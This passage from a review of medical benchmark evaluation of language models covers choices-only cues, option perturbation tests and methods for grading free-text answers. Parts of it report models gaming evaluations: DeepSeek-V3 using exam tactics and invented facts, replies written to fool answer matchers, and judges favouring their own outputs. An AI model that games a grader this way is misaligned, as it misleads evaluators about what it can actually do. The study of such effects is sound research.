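A later model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the options, so the options alone accounted for almost half of its advantage over chance. Its written reasoning included invented facts, analogies with real autoimmune diseases, and exam tactics, such as the claim in one case that highly specific answers "are often correct when other choices are generic". Length did not seem to matter here, since the options it picked were not significantly longer or shorter than the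 others.

The language models that wrote the questions may have introduced some of these cues. When a model writes a question from a textbook passage, it can take the right answer from the passage but has to make up the wrong ones, which may sound less connected to the question. Griot and colleagues used two different language models to write the questions, shuffled the options and had physicians review a sample. They argue that any remaining bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given how badly the physicians did. But a person can miss a statistical pattern that a language model picks up, so the physicians' scores don't rule out that explanation. The two models that wrote the questions might also produce the same cues.

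The study shows that models can do well on a plausible-looking medical exam without having learned the material. It doesn't measure how much of a MedQA score comes from the same tactics. In 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found much less information in the options of existing medical image questions. Given the options alone, 13 configurations of open models averaged 29.7% on sets where chance was mostly between 17% and 25%. Griot and colleagues suggest that a better test would use real clinical knowledge published after the models' training ended.

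### How reasoning models use the options

Recent models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which lets them compare the options and test each one. Raman and colleagues studied the effect in 27 models on 15 question sets. They showed the models the options before they reasoned, after they reasoned, or not at all.

Large models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote an answer without them. The difference was even larger for reasoning models. Only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them had a harmless explanation, which is that the model worked out an answer, found that it wasn't on the list and picked the closest option. Some of the gap may come from grading, because a program compared the written answers with the key and could have rejected correct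 answers that were worded differently.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to models' open-ended answers when the models saw the options only after reasoning. This worked best for models that can pick an option without further reasoning, since a reasoning model can start again once it sees the options.

Reasoning helps much less when the stem is missing. In the 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues, turning reasoning on raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and question set, and the gains were smaller than with the full question. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason more barely helped. Raman's team found that every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model on choices-only tests, but the models also differed in training and general ability. The larger advantage of reasoning models on full questions probably comes from using the options together with the question,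 for example by checking each option against the details of a case.

### Whether models rely on cues when they can see the question

A model that can guess the answer from the options alone may still use the question when it is given. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models do. They searched six commonsense question sets for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had different right answers. For example, "the sun" would be right for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignored the question would pick the same option both times and score only 50%.

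They built 820 such questions and gave them to 12 open models. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original sets, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.9. If a model had ranked high because of shortcuts, it should have fallen behind on the new questions, and none did. This is good evidence that shortcuts did not determine the ranking. It is weaker evidence about the level of the scores, because the order could stay the same if cues had raised every model's score by a similar amount. The test also covered only everyday knowledge and models that are now old.

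In the newer *BenchMarker* audit, ten models from 2025 and earlier averaged 77% both on questions with shortcuts and on those without. If the models relied on shortcuts during a normal exam, they should do better on the questions that have them. Removing those questions also did not change the models' ranking.

The best evidence from medicine comes from García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón's study of the Spanish specialty exams, which people wrote for human candidates. A program that used only surface features of the questions got 34.4% of the 839 questions right, and always picking the longest option scored 34.6%. Chance on these four-option exams is 25%, so the cues helped, but only a little. Even if the best model configuration had used all of them, they could not explain most of its 94.8% score. The researchers also found no clear association between the surface features and whether the models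 answered correctly.

The same study compared the models' mistakes with those of human candidates. All 12 model configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so the moderate correlation of 0.40 between human and model difficulty comes largely from the other 160. When the models made a mistake, they chose the distractor most popular with people about as often as its plausibility would predict, with no sign that they particularly favored or avoided the wrong answers people choose.

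Answer options can also help a model in ways that don't depend on surface features. A program that measures length and wording can't detect whether the model recognised a drug name it would not have recalled, or ruled out three diagnoses and accepted the fourth. In the warfarin example at the start of this section, the model would pick the correct answer only because ciprofloxacin was missing from the options, even if all four were the same length and equally well written.

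## What happens when the options are reordered or the right one is removed

A doctor who knows that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises the INR of a patient on warfarin will pick it whether it is option C or option A. In a *perturbation test*, researchers change something that should not matter to anyone who knows the answer, then ask the model the question again to see whether its answer changes. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, uses "robustness" to mean the ability to maintain performance despite such changes. People are not perfectly robust either, as the negative cueing among the Leiden students showed.

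The test is fair only if the changed question is as hard as the original. Moving an option from C to A doesn't affect the difficulty, but removing the right answer may, so results from that change are harder to interpret.

### Changing the order of the options

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from the school science set ARC. They rotated the options so that each question appeared with the correct answer in every position, which makes comparisons between positions fair.

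They measured sensitivity to order in two ways. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes across rotations. *RStd* is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the positions of the correct option, so it is high for a model that does much better when the correct option is A than when it is D.

A model can do well on RStd and badly on flip rate. For example, a model might answer each of four questions correctly in three of four rotations, missing the first question when the correct option is A, the second when it is B, and so on. Its accuracy would be 75% at every position, so its RStd would be zero, but its flip rate would be 100%.

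These are the results on MMLU when the models answered directly:

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.56 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no bias toward particular positions, but it still changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions, so it was right in every order on at most 77.5% of them. These models are small or inexpensive. Flip rates were lower on the easier ARC questions, at 6% for GPT-4.1 mini and 30% for Llama.

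Stability and accuracy did not consistently improve together. When GPT-4.1 mini first wrote an answer without seeing the options and then had it matched to one of them, its flip rate fell by 7.6 percentage points, but its accuracy hardly changed. Reasoning before answering raised Llama's accuracy by 6.5 points and lowered its RStd to 0.81, but the model still changed its answer on 53% of questions. A developer who checked only for a bias toward certain positions would have missed this remaining instability.

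Order can also matter in medical questions, though the evidence is thinner. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, using 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Shuffling the options reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0% when the image was removed, but raised it from 66.3% to 70.9% when the image was present. These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

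Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of shortcuts and say the rise is probably due to chance or to less interference from distractors. But the two changes are similar in size, at ten questions and eight. All the models they shuffled did worse without the image, which makes pure chance less likely, but a single shuffle of 175 questions can't rule it out, and Hanna and Feng's full rotation is the better design.

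Even a sample reply in the instructions can change a score. An earlier version of the benchmark in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) gave models the sample "Correct answer is B". After the team removed it and, where possible, restricted the models' output to valid answers, the average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, while that of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 75.8% to 75.1%. The team blames a bias toward the sample answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Meditron had scored 2.6% on one English exam, far below the 20% expected from blind guessing. The scoring program probably could not read many of its replies.

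### Replacing the key with "none of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer to each, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions of these 68, reasoning step by step.

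All six models scored lower on the altered version. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) fell by 26, 34 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table disagree about which drop belongs to which model.

The study, published in *JAMA Network Open*, is based on the argument that if a model reasons through a case, removing the right answer from the list should not affect its accuracy, because the medical facts are the same. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the model relies on matching familiar patterns.

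Removing the correct answer changes the task, even if the medicine stays the same. When the correct answer is listed, a test-taker only has to find it more convincing than the other options, but once it is removed, they have to reject every option that remains. Suppose a doctor correctly rejects a wrong option 95% of the time when judging it alone. If the errors are independent, the doctor will reject all three wrong options only 86% of the time (0.95³). Someone who never missed the original questions could therefore lose 14 points even without relying on pattern matching.

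A loss of that size would account for DeepSeek-R1's fall and most of o3-mini's. The same explanation would account for Llama's 42.6% only if the model accepted each distractor about a quarter of the time. It could do so because its knowledge is weak, or because it tends to pick the best option available, which is often sensible when a question asks for the "most likely" cause. Bedi and colleagues tested no human participants, so their study cannot show how far doctors' scores would have fallen on the same questions.

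The 32 questions that failed the clinician's check were nearly a third of the total. If "none" is not clearly right on that many questions once the correct option is removed, a study that makes the swap automatically will mark some defensible answers as wrong.

Lasik and colleagues made the same swap on a much larger scale in Polish medical, dental, pharmacy and laboratory exams, some of which also exist in English. They selected questions with automatic text filters and, unlike Bedi's team, restricted replies to answer letters where they could, which left no room for written reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B was in both studies. Its accuracy on the English version of the Polish final medical exam fell from 82.6% to 14.1%, a drop of 68 points, compared with 38 in the earlier study. The studies also used different exams, so the difference has no single cause, but the size of the drop clearly depends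 on more than the model's knowledge.

Llama's 14.1% is below the 20% that blind guessing would give on a five-option question, which suggests that it was biased against "none". MediPhi, a small medical model, showed the opposite pattern on the Polish version of the same exam, where its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 61.0% when "none" replaced the correct answer. Lasik and colleagues conclude that it had become too biased toward that option, although in English its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 20.1%.

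A program that always chose "none" would get every altered question right in either study. To control for this, a researcher should put "none" in place of a distractor in some questions, so that it is sometimes wrong. MediPhi would lose points on those questions, and Llama's results would look less poor. Including "none" in both versions of each question would be a stronger control, because the versions would then differ only in whether the right answer was listed. A clinician's check removes the questions that still have a defensible answer, but it does not correct for a model's tendency to choose "none".

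The problem also affects models newer than those of 2024 and early 2025. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B, released in 2026 and the strongest model in the Polish study, fell from 89.0% to 57.0% on the English final medical exam. But Lasik and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, and the results for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini suggest that models allowed to reason before answering would lose less accuracy.

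### Making the model find every true statement

Many questions in the Polish exams have options that combine several statements. One lists three statements about the complications of chemotherapy and asks which are true. The options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only", and the correct answer is "1, 2". A student who knows that statement 1 is true and statement 3 is false can choose the correct answer without knowing anything about statement 2.

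Lasik and colleagues removed the combinations and told the models to list the true statements. A reply counted as correct only if it listed all of the true statements and no others. On the Polish final medical exam, Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy on such questions fell from 84.0% to 62.8%.

Guessing explains a little of this gap. The standard correction reduces the original 84.0% to 80.0%, which would leave a gap of 17 points even if nobody could guess a right answer in the new format. Those 17 points are a reasonable measure of how much the combinations had helped. Unlike the "none" questions, this format adds no unfamiliar option for a model to favour or avoid. It requires more knowledge, because the model has to judge all three statements, and in that respect it is closer to what a doctor would want from a written answer.

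The benchmark has 38,431 questions, and about 68% of them can be changed in one of four ways. The third change removes options such as "answers A and B are correct" and requires the model to mark every correct answer. The fourth removes all the options. Across the first three changes, Qwen3.5-122B lost about 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones.

### Weaker distractors, extra options and "I don't know"

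Gu and colleagues also left the correct option in place and replaced one to four of the distractors in the 175 image questions with options from unrelated questions. When all four distractors were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. Its accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate expected from random guessing.

In the second result, the right answer was still on the list, so GPT-5 must have been getting its advantage from the original distractors. They may have helped because question writers choose distractors that resemble the key, or because the full set of options let the model recognise a question from its training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the score without the image did not come from reading the case, since many of the stems contained little more than a request for the diagnosis.

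Adding options is less informative than reordering them or removing the right one. Scores fall anyway because blind guesses succeed less often, and some of the new distractors may themselves be correct, as in MMLU-Pro. A researcher would have to correct for guessing and check every new option before attributing the rest of the drop to the model.

An "I don't know" option tests whether a model will use it when it should. Gu and colleagues replaced one distractor with "Unknown". When a question can't be answered without its missing image, "Unknown" is the honest choice, but the scoring still counted only the original key as right. Accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. If a model ignores "Unknown", it has four options to choose from, which raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 25%. The models seem to have treated "Unknown" as another wrong option to rule out. The models in *Honesty over Accuracy*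 also made little use of "I don't know". GPT-4o, however, often refused to answer when the image was missing, which was the more careful response, and scored 3.4%.

The preprint also tested a change that should alter the model's answer. In 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a distractor, which made that distractor the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% on the original questions to 51.7% on the altered ones. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

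The study's six models all date from 2025 or earlier and were old by the time the journal version appeared. The preprint reports that newer generations did better under the altered conditions, though only modestly, so its exact figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The findings about the questions are less dated. GPT-5 scored 86.6% on a set of image questions from the medical journal *JAMA* and 82.9% with the images removed. Since a 2025 model could answer most of those questions without seeing the images, a high score from a newer model is no better evidence that it can interpret images.

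### Seven versions of every question

Most perturbation tests compare two versions of a question, but *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of each of about 3,150 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. Besides the standard form, there was one version with the correct answer always in position D, one with Roman numerals instead of letters, one with no labels, one with an instruction to pick the three wrong options, and one with "None of the provided options" in place of the correct answer. In the seventh version, the model wrote an open answer, which a judge model then matched to one of the original options.

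The researchers define two measures. *ReAcc* is the share of questions the model gets right in all seven versions. *ReCon* is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, whether right or wrong. Take four invented questions:

| Question | Answers across the seven versions | Counts for ReAcc | Counts for ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right seven times | yes | yes |
| 2 | The same wrong answer seven times | no | yes |
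| 3 | Right six times, wrong once | no | no |
| 4 | Right three times, wrong four times | no | no |

The model is right in 16 of 28 cases, an average accuracy of 57%. Its ReAcc is 25% and its ReCon is 50%. Cocchieri and colleagues describe both as measures of reliability, but ReCon doesn't depend on whether the answers are true, so a model that always repeated the same false belief would get a perfect score.

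GPT-5-mini, the best of the eleven models, had an average accuracy of 84.4%, a ReAcc of 58.0% and a ReCon of 62.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as accurate on average, at 82.0%, but its ReAcc was only 45.6%. The models did worst on the short questions of MedMCQA. GPT-5-mini got every version right for 39.1% of them, compared with 65.9% of MedQA questions.

Together, the two measures show how often a model is right when it gives the same answer throughout. GPT-5-mini was right roughly nine times in ten in those cases, while MedGemma-4B, a small medical model with a ReAcc of 3.3% and a ReCon of 6.2%, was right only about half the time. Medical training did not reliably help, since two of the three medical models did worse than the general models they came from and the third, Llama3-Med42-8B, did somewhat better.

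ReAcc is strict, so a model can score low without its answers being close to random. GPT-5-mini's errors were concentrated on certain questions. If they had been random, its accuracy of 84.4% would have given a ReAcc of about 30%. ReAcc can't be higher than a model's accuracy on the hardest version, which was the one with "none" for models of every size. When a model changed its answer just once, the cause was usually that version, the instruction to pick the wrong options, or the open answer. New labels and a new order had much less effect. Much of the gap between accuracy and ReAcc therefore comes from the versions that change the task.

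Some of the variation in answers may not come from the changes to the questions. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once and left the reasoning models at their default settings, which allow some randomness. A model might have given different answers to some questions even if it had seen the standard version seven times, and only repeating that version could show how often.

The open answers make a better control possible for the "none" version. If a model writes the right diagnosis without seeing any options, then picks a distractor when that diagnosis is missing from the list, it can't have failed because it was unable to produce the answer. Cocchieri and colleagues compared the model's answers on each version with its own open answers, and those on the "none" version disagreed most often. But they counted agreement for right and wrong open answers together, so the comparison does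 not show how many of the models' failures followed a correct open answer.

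## How free-text answers are graded, and how often multiple choice agrees

Testing whether a model that picks the right option could also have written the right answer requires grading the written answer. If a grader rejects "co-trimoxazole" because the answer key says "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole", the model will seem to have needed the options when it didn't. The comparison also requires questions that still make sense without the options.

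### Questions that need their options

Some exam questions depend on their answer options. Without the list, "Which of the following drugs does not raise the INR?" has thousands of possible answers. Researchers who convert exams to open questions therefore screen the questions first. The filter in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) rejects questions with phrases such as "which of the following", "EXCEPT" or "NOT true", and those that ask what "best describes" something, since the best option depends on the others. For *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), GPT-5.2 screened 4,958 medical questions and flagged those that ask for a false statement, those whose options refer to one another, and entries that merely name a body part. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar screening of MedQA, which also excluded questions that depend on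 a missing image or heart tracing.

Filters that look for phrases can exclude questions that are answerable without their options. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) gives "Which of the following is the body cavity that contains the pituitary gland?" as an example of a stem that refers to its options, but anyone who knows the anatomy could answer it without them. After filtering, 3,367 of roughly 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions remained.

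Chandak and colleagues instead had a model, DeepSeek V3, rate how well each MMLU-Pro question could be answered without options, from 1 to 10, and kept the 5,500 questions rated 8 or higher. Two of them then checked 800 of these by hand, balanced by subject, and agreed that only 493 were specific enough and had a single right answer. GPQA-Diamond went through only the manual check, and 126 of its 198 questions passed. The filtering removed well over half of MMLU-Pro but only about a third of GPQA-Diamond.

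Filtering removed many questions in law, psychology and history, while questions with numerical answers tended to remain. Results on the remaining questions therefore apply mainly to subjects with definite answers. Some bad questions also get through. When Lasik and colleagues asked physicians to grade 1,200 open answers to filtered Polish exam questions, the physicians threw out 167 of the answers because the question was invalid. Leaving such questions in an open test makes the multiple-choice options look more helpful than they are.

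### Five ways to grade an open answer

| Method | What the grader receives | What the grader returns | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer and a reference answer | Identical or not | Rejects right answers in other words |
| Human experts | The question, the answer and usually a reference | Correct, incorrect or sometimes "can't judge" | Experts disagree, and they are slow |
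| Model judge without a reference | The question and the answer | Correct or incorrect | Accepts plausible wrong answers |
| Answer matching | The question, the answer and a reference | Match or no match | Rejects right answers the reference doesn't cover, and overlooks errors elsewhere in the reply |
| Rubric | The question, the answer and a list of criteria worth points | A verdict on each criterion and a total | Graders disagree about criteria, and whatever the list omits goes unscored |

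*Exact match* is easy to compute but can reject many acceptable answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five models fill in blanks on German medical flashcards. They deliberately chose a sample in which 3,040 of the 3,800 questions had no model answer identical to the reference. Exact match would score every answer to those 3,040 questions as wrong, but physicians accepted 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to them.

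*Human experts* can recognise a synonym, but they don't always agree on what counts as correct. On the 200 flashcards that all ten physicians graded with the reference in view, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on an average of 84.1% of answers. Physicians could also decline to judge, and the typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Expert grading also takes time. Chandak and colleagues spent about five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question, reading four models' responses.

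A *model judge without a reference* has to work out the correct answer itself. If it makes the same error about warfarin as the model being tested, it will accept the wrong answer. When Chandak and colleagues examined the mistakes of two such judges, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 80% were wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

A *rubric* suits long replies that no single reference answer could cover. For the warfarin patient, it might add points for naming the antibiotic and for advising another INR test, and subtract points for advice to raise the warfarin dose. HealthBench, a set of health conversations, uses this method. Graders can still disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 such judgments.

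Rubric scores also depend on which model does the grading. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models scored the same medical responses with the same rubrics. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians and Gemini both gave an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59%.

A model judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on which experts are counted. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found agreement rates from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

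### One answer through answer matching

In *answer matching*, a second model, the matcher, decides whether a free-text answer means the same as the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues instruct the matcher that an answer must contain at least as much information as the reference. The answer may use different words, be more specific or add other correct answers. The matcher doesn't need to decide whether the answer is medically correct.

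Take the question about the patient whose INR rose after an antibiotic. The reference is "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole", and the matcher sees the stem, the reference and one reply. Under those instructions, it should give these verdicts:

| Reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Co-trimoxazole" | Match | Another name for the same drug |
| "Bactrim, because it slows the breakdown of warfarin" | Match | A brand name with extra detail |
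| "A sulfa antibiotic" | No match | Too vague, since it names a class of drugs |
| "Ciprofloxacin" | No match | A different drug |
| "Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, so double the next warfarin dose" | Match | Contains the reference |

The matcher accepts a numerical reply if it differs from the reference by less than 1% of the average of the two. If the reference is 5.00, a reply of 5.04 passes and 5.10 fails.

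The last two replies in the table show the limits of the method. A physician might accept ciprofloxacin when there are no options to rule it out. Doubling the warfarin dose could cause a dangerous bleed, but that advice isn't part of the comparison. Philipp and colleagues told their physicians to reject any answer containing a false statement, which is closer to what a patient needs.

Both problems occur in practice. Lasik and colleagues had a senior physician review 74 answers on which human experts disagreed with a model judge that had the reference answer. Some answers fitted a valid reading of the question that the exam writers had not intended. Others contained unnecessary material that included a mistake. The model judge was also more lenient, accepting 270 of 743 answers while the experts accepted 220, and it relied more on overlap with the reference's wording.

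### Measuring agreement with Scott's π

The simplest way to compare free-text grades with multiple-choice results is to count how often the two formats produce the same result on a question, though this count can be misleading. For example, if a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a useless grader that marks every answer as correct will be right 70% of the time.

*Scott's π* (pi) corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. Let Po be the share of questions on which the two verdicts agree, and let p and q be the shares that each method marks as correct. Pe is the agreement to expect if both methods handed out verdicts at random at their average pass rate:

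> π = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)
>
> Pe = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)²

A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The grader that marks everything as correct gets −0.18.

Here are invented results for one model on 100 questions:

| | Open answer right | Open answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 58 | 30 | 88 |
| Multiple choice wrong | 2 | 10 | 12 |
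| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The formats agree on 58 + 10 = 68 questions, so Po is 0.68. The pass rates are 0.88 and 0.60, which average 0.74. This gives

> Pe = 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615
>
> π = (0.68 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) ≈ 0.17

The two formats agree mainly because both mark most answers as right. The multiple-choice exam identifies only 10 of the 40 questions that the model can't answer unaided, so it would be little help to a developer trying to find them.

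Many medical studies report a similar statistic, Cohen's κ (kappa), which calculates chance agreement from each method's own pass rate instead of the average. For this table, κ is 0.25. If the 32 disagreements were split evenly, with 16 questions right only with options and 16 right only without, both formats would score 74% and κ would fall to 0.17. κ is therefore higher when the exam overstates the model's accuracy by 28 points than when it measures that accuracy exactly. Chandak and colleagues chose π because such a difference doesn't raise it. The difference doesn't lower it either, as π is 0.17 in both cases, so the two scores still have to be compared separately.

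### How well multiple choice agreed with open answers

Chandak and colleagues started with the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based program can reliably check free-text answers to these problems, and a multiple-choice version already existed. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and compared the results of each grading method with the program's grading of the free-text answers.

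| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Picking the option the model finds most likely as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 as an answer matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as an answer matcher | 0.97 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer. Judging each option separately removed most of the resulting inflation in accuracy. This method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement score (π) of 0.43 shows that it still misgraded many individual questions.

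Graders did much better with a reference answer. The matcher, with 1.7 billion parameters, agreed with the program far more often than DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters but had no reference. A judge without a reference has to solve the problem or at least spot the mistake, while a matcher only has to check whether two expressions are equal.

The 0.26 and 0.97 figures are not directly comparable, however. The matcher and the program grade the same written answer, while the multiple-choice version requires a new attempt from the model, so some of the disagreement may be random. But random variation alone should produce errors in both directions about equally often, and 85% of these errors were in the same direction.

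The team needed human graders for the free-text answers. On MMLU-Pro, they graded 800 responses, 200 each from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, they graded 792 responses, since all four models answered all 198 questions. Two team members graded each set independently, with web search and calculators, and rated whether each question was specific and had only one answer. The comparison used only the questions that met both criteria, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

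The methods ranked in the same order as on MATH. The larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference agreed less with the human graders, and multiple choice agreed less still. On the filtered GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% when the options were removed, and the best model scored 60%. Several models changed places in the rankings.

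The human graders compared each response with the reference answer because they couldn't be experts in every subject. This method favours answer matching over a model that judges responses without a reference answer. A wrong reference answer would also cause the same grading errors in both the humans and the matcher. The study is good evidence that models can replace humans in comparing responses with reference answers, but it can't show that the reference answers are right.

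The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer graders do at least as well on short answers. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each open answer by vote, with access to the reference answer. These automatic grades matched the human majority grade on about 95% of 200 sampled responses, while pairs of human graders agreed with each other on about 92%.

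Medical answers seem to be harder to grade. Lasik and colleagues' judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians at a κ of 0.65. In the German flashcard study, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the panel's consensus on 87.8% of answers, close to the 88.3% for a physician measured against the other nine. But Qwen3-4B, which had come close to human graders in Chandak's study, agreed with the consensus on only 78.8%. The German task was harder because graders had to check that an answer was complete and free of errors. A matcher that works well on English science questions therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on medical answers in another language.

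Answer matching was also generally no more expensive than multiple choice for the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues ran on both question sets, because models write longer replies when they are given options. On one question about a gas that doubles its volume, Gemma 3 27B calculated an entropy change of 2.88 J/K, which was not among the ten options, so it chose 3.2 J/K as the closest. Without options, it stopped at 2.89 J/K. Both answers were wrong because the question asked for the total entropy change, which is zero.

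### Several right answers and attempts to fool the grader

Chandak and colleagues' results apply only to questions with one right answer. For a question such as "Name a drug that raises the INR of a patient on warfarin", a matcher with a single reference will reject dozens of correct answers. The team suggests giving the matcher a list of references, but the list has to include every correct answer that differs in meaning. For some tasks, it's easier to check an answer directly. A pharmacist could check a model's answer in a database of drug interactions without knowing which drug the examiner had in mind.

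A model might also write its answer to suit the grader, for example by naming several drugs so that the matcher is more likely to find the right one. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but Khatore and colleagues prompted two models to write long, vague or contradictory replies to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, then had four small or inexpensive matchers grade them.

These replies mostly scored lower than ordinary ones. Matchers limited to yes or no were harder to fool than matchers that could give partial credit. Gemma-2-2B was an unreliable matcher even without any tricks, and in some cases it marked every answer correct. The models used the same simple prompts for every question, so the results are weak evidence about a model trained to score well with a particular matcher. Chandak and colleagues recommend reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that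 does well only with the matcher will look suspicious.

A grader may also favour its own answers. In the German study, four of five models marked their own answers as correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of this in their matchers, and *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* found no systematic self-preference among its three judges. The risk seems to depend on the model and the task, and a developer can reduce it by using a grader from another company.

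### The case for keeping multiple choice

Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) considered open answers for *PRISMM-Bench* but decided against them. The benchmark contains 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. In the standard version, a model receives the relevant parts of the paper and identifies what is wrong by choosing from four options.

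To test free-text answers, the team had eight models describe the inconsistency in their own words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V then rated each description from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the known inconsistency. Even with this reference, the judges often disagreed. GPT-5 gave scores above 3 to 18% of the descriptions by one small model, InternVL3.5 8B, while GLM-4.5V gave such scores to 42%. When the judges did not see the parts of the paper, InternVL3.5 38B ranked sixth by Gemini's ratings and third by GLM-4.5V's.

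Selch and colleagues describe two further problems with using language models as judges, neither of which affects an answer key. GPT-5 can rate the same answer differently on a second reading because users can't turn off the randomness in its output. They also report that judges favoured models from their own family.

Despite their disagreement, all three judges ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in the top two places, whether or not they were given the parts of the paper. The rankings also give mixed evidence of favouritism, since Gemini ranked itself first when it was given the paper but ranked GPT-5 first when it wasn't.

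The judges' task also differed from answer matching, because they rated on a five-point scale how close one description of a problem was to another. Two careful people could easily disagree on whether a partly right description deserves a 2 or a 3, but there is much less room for opinion on whether "Bactrim" is the same drug as trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three judges from different companies compared short answers about the news with reference answers. All three agreed on 805 of 850, and the chatbots' overall accuracy was between 70.2% and 71.1% whichever judge graded them.

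Selch and colleagues' results therefore give good reason to distrust a single model's ratings of long, open descriptions, but they are weak evidence against answer matching for short factual questions. Keeping the options also caused problems. In an early version of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right option 57.6% of the time without seeing any part of the paper. The team then rewrote the options in a uniform, structured format to hide differences in style. This lowered the model's accuracy to 34.0%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

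## How far medical scores fall when the options are taken away

A model's *format gap* is its multiple-choice accuracy minus its open-answer accuracy on the same questions, in percentage points. Researchers have reported gaps of about 2 to 40 points on medical questions. A model that scores 90% on a multiple-choice medical exam could therefore score anywhere from about 50% to 88% on the same questions without the options.

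### Four comparisons

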